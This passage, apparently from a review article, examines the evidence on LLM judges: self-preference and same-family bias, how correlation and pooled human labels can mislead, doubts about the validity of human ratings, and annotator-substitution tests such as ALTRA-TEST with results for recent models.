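If the judges overrate machine-written text, this lowers their correlation with human judgments only when the ranking also includes human-written text. Topical Chat and Persona Chat contain both human-written and machine-written replies, so they could be used to test for this, but the study does not report it.

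An uneven bonus could lower the correlation within machine-written text, for example if the judge favoured texts that resemble its own writing. This is plausible given work by Wataoka and others, cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), which shows that judges give higher scores to text they find more predictable, whoever wrote it. When the judge assigns labels instead of scores, even a uniform bonus can lower kappa by changing "unsound" labels to "sound". JUDGE-BENCH does not show whether either effect occurred.

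### Tests of self-preference

Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment to separate models' general preference for machine-written text from a preference for their own. In the experiment, five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, then chose between each machine-written description and a human-written one. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. But the models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences predicted, with a 95% interval from -0.8 to 4.6. The models all date from before 2025. Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.

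When a judge compares answers, it may prefer its own because it is better, so raw scores are hard to interpret. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports raw scores for ten recent judges. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of other models, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. According to Żatuchin's summary, the apparent self-preference disappeared on three of four criteria after the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's severity. Merely labelling a selection as the judge's own also shifted the scores.

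Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer when that answer was wrong or inferior, then replaced it with another model's equally unsuccessful answer and measured again. A judge that is only confused by a hard question should be as likely to vote for the other model's answer as for its own. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 36%, almost exactly the same as for other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probability was 65%, 23 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline set by other models' answers, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was most consistent in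 the Qwen2.5 models and tended to be stronger in larger models.

Self-preference can also be negative. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that two other LLMs had scored as nearly equal. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a judge chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against 42%. The baseline corrects for how often a judge fails to choose the same answer in both orders, but not for its other preferences, so a judge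 that prefers long answers and also writes them will appear to favour itself.

The clearest evidence for self-preference comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers that compared how the LLM that wrote each answer ranked it with how a panel of outside LLMs ranked it. The LLMs ranked their own answers higher than the panel did, even when they had no scoring guide and did not know who had written what. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly. The bias was about as large for answers from other models in the same family, which suggests that the judges favour a familiar kind of answer and need not recognise their own. Because the panel was also made up of LLMs, the comparison does not show whose rankings were closer to physicians' views.

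Judges also favour related models when they never see their own output. *Who Judges Matters* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that judges from the four families of downloadable models gave answers from their own family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. In JUDGE-BENCH, this preference could have affected GPT-4o's judgments of GPT-3's reasoning in ROSCOE. But GPT-4o's correlations there average 0.61, about the same as the 0.59 of Llama-3.1-70B, from a different family, and its kappas average 0.33 against Llama's 0.39. If GPT-4o did favour GPT-3's reasoning, the effect was too small to stand out in these averages.

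## What evidence justifies replacing human judges

In the first version of their study, from June 2024, Bavaresco and colleagues concluded that LLMs were "not yet ready to systematically replace human judges". In the final version, they dropped this verdict and recommended validating an LLM judge against human judgments on the same task before using it. The scores hardly changed between versions, so they cannot explain the new conclusion. The change is partly one of emphasis, since the researchers had already called for calibration on every new dataset in the first version's introduction. But the later advice is also easier to defend than a verdict on one generation of models, because it still applies when better ones come out.

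### The case for validating on each task

If language models' agreement with human judges varies widely from task to task, and agreement on one task does not predict agreement on another, then the only way to find out how well a model judges on a task is to measure it on that task.

The 2024 scores establish the first premise, at least for that year's models. They support the second only indirectly, because JUDGE-BENCH includes no attempt to predict scores. But obvious predictors such as the type of task, a model's average score, the annotators' expertise and the source of the text did poorly. A larger collection of datasets might reveal a better predictor.

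For the same reason, a good validation result applies only to the model, the prompt and the kind of text that the researchers tested. If they switch to a newer version of the model, they need to validate it again.

### How correlation can mislead

The advice doesn't specify what to measure. JUDGE-BENCH compares each model with a pooled human label, and Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond Correlation* that this can make a judge look better than it is. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Agreement among the five people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.70. Agreement between the human majority and Claude 3 Sonnet was 0.72, so the model looked as good as a person. The result changed when they sorted the items by how many people agreed.

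| People who gave the same label | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between model and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model had the higher alpha only where people disagreed. On items where all five people agreed, it gave a different answer 11% of the time. Some such answers are clearly wrong. In a similar dataset, one sentence describes two women embracing and the other says that men are fighting outside a deli. All five people called this a contradiction, but Llama-3.1-8B answered "neutral".

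Comparing the model with an alpha of 1.00 is too harsh, though, because the alpha is perfect only as a result of Elangovan and colleagues grouping these items by unanimity. A sixth person would not always have agreed with the other five. Suppose everyone gives the right answer 90% of the time on every item. Five people would then be unanimous on about 59% of items, much as in MNLI, and a sixth would agree with them on 90% of those, just above the model's 89%. In practice, the unanimous items are probably among the easiest, so a sixth person would probably agree more than 90% of the time. A fair test would compare the model with a person whose labels were not used to group the items.

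Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed some of JUDGE-BENCH's data, using Llama-3-70B as the judge. The model and the human majority gave the same label to 97% of 60 Topical Chat replies when judging whether they were understandable, yet their alpha was -0.01. Alpha was low because the labels were again lopsided, with people considering nearly every reply understandable.

The engagingness ratings have the same problem. The median human score was 3, the top of the scale, for 58 of the 60 replies. These scores barely vary, so the low correlations on this dataset are weak evidence that models cannot recognise an engaging reply. Llama-3-70B was much stricter than the annotators, though, giving the top score to only about 30% of those 58 replies.

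Disagreement among the raters does not explain the model's poor result on DICES-350, because its alpha with the majority was lower on the conversations where at least 80% of raters agreed (-0.41) than overall (-0.25). The model's repeated answers had an alpha of 0.79 with each other, so a judge can be consistent without sharing people's standards.

Agreement between LLM judges is not enough either, because only human labels can show whether the judges also agree with humans. In a 2026 study on the European Court of Human Rights, LLM judges agreed with each other but only weakly with humans. By contrast, the best judges in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* often agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

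A judge can also correlate well with people and still give different scores. Mistral Large 2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the experts' median ratings of coherence in SummEval. The experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries, but the model almost never gave a 5. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges first for correlation with human scores and then for close agreement, measured by kappa. Of the 36 that passed the first test, only 27 passed the second.

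### When the human labels are the problem

All these comparisons take the human labels as the standard, which Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. Correlation with an existing measure is evidence for a new one only if the existing measure is valid, and they argue that human ratings of text often are not. Earlier reviews found that researchers define criteria such as fluency inconsistently or not at all, and give annotators vague instructions.

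Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that validated LLM judges against SummEval's human fluency ratings, and found that the models' instructions differed from the annotators'. The annotators saw five summaries at a time and rated fluency from 1 to 5, considering whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. The first paper asked the model for a score from 1 to 3 and added spelling and word choice to the definition. The second used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100, and described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave no definition and asked either for the more fluent of two summaries or for a score from 1 to 10. A low correlation in such a paper may only mean that the model was given a different task from the annotators.

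A high correlation can also be misleading. LLM judges often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, so a judge might match human fluency ratings just by recognising good summaries in general. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that people and models may agree because they share the same biases. Ruling that out requires evidence beyond a comparison with the same annotators, such as a known correct answer or a check on the annotators.

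### Testing the judge as a substitute annotator

Even with valid labels, a researcher cannot tell from a correlation of 0.6 whether to use the LLM judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and checks, item by item, whether the LLM's judgment or the omitted annotator's is closer to those of the remaining annotators.

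Because the LLM is cheaper, it is allowed a margin of 10 percentage points against crowd workers, 15 against trained annotators and 20 against experts. For example, if an expert is at least as close as the LLM on 80% of the items, the LLM must be at least as close as the expert on significantly more than 60%. The LLM passes the test if it meets the lowered threshold against at least half of the annotators.

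Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. No model passed on SummEval with a plain prompt. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Pro passed on average over random subsets of 100 ratings, probably because the examples showed how the experts used the scale.

The test has a practical drawback, which is that the same annotators must label many of the items. Crowd workers often label only a few each, and many datasets do not record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Their test, published in November 2026, needs only three or more human labels per item and works as follows:

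1. Draw a random sample of the labelled items, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once.
2. Pick three human labels for each item and calculate alpha for these all-human panels.
3. Replace one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the LLM's label and calculate alpha again.
4. Check whether disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, has risen by less than 10%.
5. Repeat the procedure several hundred times. The LLM passes if it stays within the limit in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

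If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so the mixed panels need an alpha above 0.56. The rule allows a smaller drop in alpha where people agree more. At a human alpha of 0.90, the mixed panels need more than 0.89.

The 10% limit is looser than it sounds because it applies to the whole panel's disagreement. In a panel of two people and an LLM, only two of the three pairs of labels include the LLM's. If the LLM uses each label about as often as people do, it can disagree with them 15% more than they disagree with each other before the panel's overall disagreement rises by 10%.

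Omar and colleagues chose the 10% limit using simulations with known correct labels. With 200 items, judges more accurate than the simulated annotators passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate judges passed 88% of the time.

Another check of the test used CIFAR-10H, a real dataset with known answers, in which people sort small photographs into ten categories. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a correct answer, but weaker evidence for tasks such as rating coherence, where human judgment defines the standard.

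### Results for 2026 models

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with 300 items from each. Some models can't handle every medium, so this left 201 pairs of model and dataset. With chain-of-thought prompting, 71 pairs (35.3%) passed, and 95 (47.3%) passed with the best prompt for each pair.

The second figure is somewhat inflated because each judge had up to five attempts on the same items and only the best one counted. The best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, passed in 41.3% of pairs. Someone who tries several prompts should retest the best one on new items.

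Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. It also passed on 16 with worked examples alone, but on only 12 with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17 datasets, as did Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

The dataset mattered more than the judge. Every judge passed the test on CEBaB, where the task is to identify a restaurant review's star rating. None passed it on four other datasets, which cover persuasiveness, hate speech, image captions and the intensity of loneliness. High human agreement did not guarantee a pass. For loneliness, the human alpha was 0.90, but replacing one label with a model's reduced it to at most 0.69. These results support the second premise of the argument for validation with evidence from much newer models.

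About 100 items were often enough for a judge to pass the test. Judges that passed with 300 items needed 115 on average. With three labels per item, a test on 100 items takes 300 human labels. Labelling all 1,600 summaries in SummEval three times for a single quality takes 4,800, so validating a judge saves many labels on a dataset of that size but few on a small one. Tasks with only two possible labels need more items. In the simulations, more accurate judges passed the test on such tasks only 82% of the time, even with 200 items.

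Whether a model passes as a judge also depends on the test. Omar and colleagues ran both tests on nine datasets, with a 10-point allowance in the older one, and got the same result for 68 of 94 judge-dataset pairs. A little under half of the pairs passed each test, so chance alone would produce agreement on about half of them, and the kappa between the tests is only about 0.44. On EPIC, a dataset about irony, nine of the 11 judges passed the new test and none passed the old one.

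### DICES-350 and SummEval

Two of the text datasets, DICES-350 and SummEval, are also in JUDGE-BENCH. The table shows the alpha of the mixed panels for six of the 11 judges, each with its best prompt.

| Judge | DICES-350 (human alpha 0.20) | Result | SummEval (human alpha 0.60) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | Pass | 0.65 | Pass |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.10 | Fail | 0.61 | Pass |
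| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | Pass | 0.56 | Fail |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.19 | Pass | 0.53 | Fail |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | Pass | 0.56 | Fail |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | Fail | 0.50 | Fail |

The other five judges failed on both datasets. In total, four of the 11 passed on DICES-350 and two on SummEval, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on both. On SummEval it raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65, so it agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other.

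These numbers are not comparable with the 2024 scores. JUDGE-BENCH uses different measures and compares a model with the pooled human label, while the alphas in the table measure agreement among three labels, two of them human. On DICES-350, alpha would still be about 0.07 if the model agreed with people no better than chance and used each label as often as they did. The prompts and the selection of items also differ, and JUDGE-BENCH averages four properties of the SummEval summaries.

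The negative kappas of 2024 suggested that models called conversations safe when people considered them unsafe. In the newer DICES-350 results, a judge with that tendency should have pulled the alpha of the mixed panels down to about zero or below, but the lowest alpha for any of the 11 judges, with any prompt, was 0.05. LLMs therefore don't inevitably reverse the human judgments on this dataset. The 2024 reversal may have come from the older models, their prompts or an error in matching the labels.

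### What a pass does not justify

The test is uninformative when people barely agree. The allowed loss grows with human disagreement, so a judge that answers at random falls within the limit once the human alpha drops below roughly 0.13. In the simulations, random judges never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but passed 62% to 92% of the time when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2.

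Five of their own 20 datasets do not meet that standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on all five, so only 11 of its 16 passes are useful evidence of its quality. Several JUDGE-BENCH datasets would not meet the standard either, including Topical Chat, the 2020 Chinese-English translations and NewsRoom.

In simulations with two groups of annotators who held different views, a judge that matched the larger group usually passed the test, while one that matched a small minority rarely did. Researchers who want a judge to represent each group can run the test separately on each group's labels.

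On DICES-350, Omar and colleagues did this for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Of the four judges that passed overall, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups. Omar and colleagues interpret these failures as misalignment that the pooled test missed, but the evidence is weak. All the failures were narrow, and if the results were independent, a judge with a 95% chance of passing in each group would have only about a 51% chance of passing in all 13.

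Finally, the test evaluates replacing one annotator out of three, while many researchers want to replace all of them. A judge that passes is roughly as good as one typical annotator, which may be much worse than a panel. If any two annotators' scores correlate at 0.6, one person's scores correlate at about 0.77 with the annotators' shared judgment, and the average of three people's scores at about 0.90. Asking the same model three times would not close this gap if it repeats its errors. Such errors matter especially when the judge compares two systems, because a consistent preference for one system's style, unlike random human errors, does not average out over more items.
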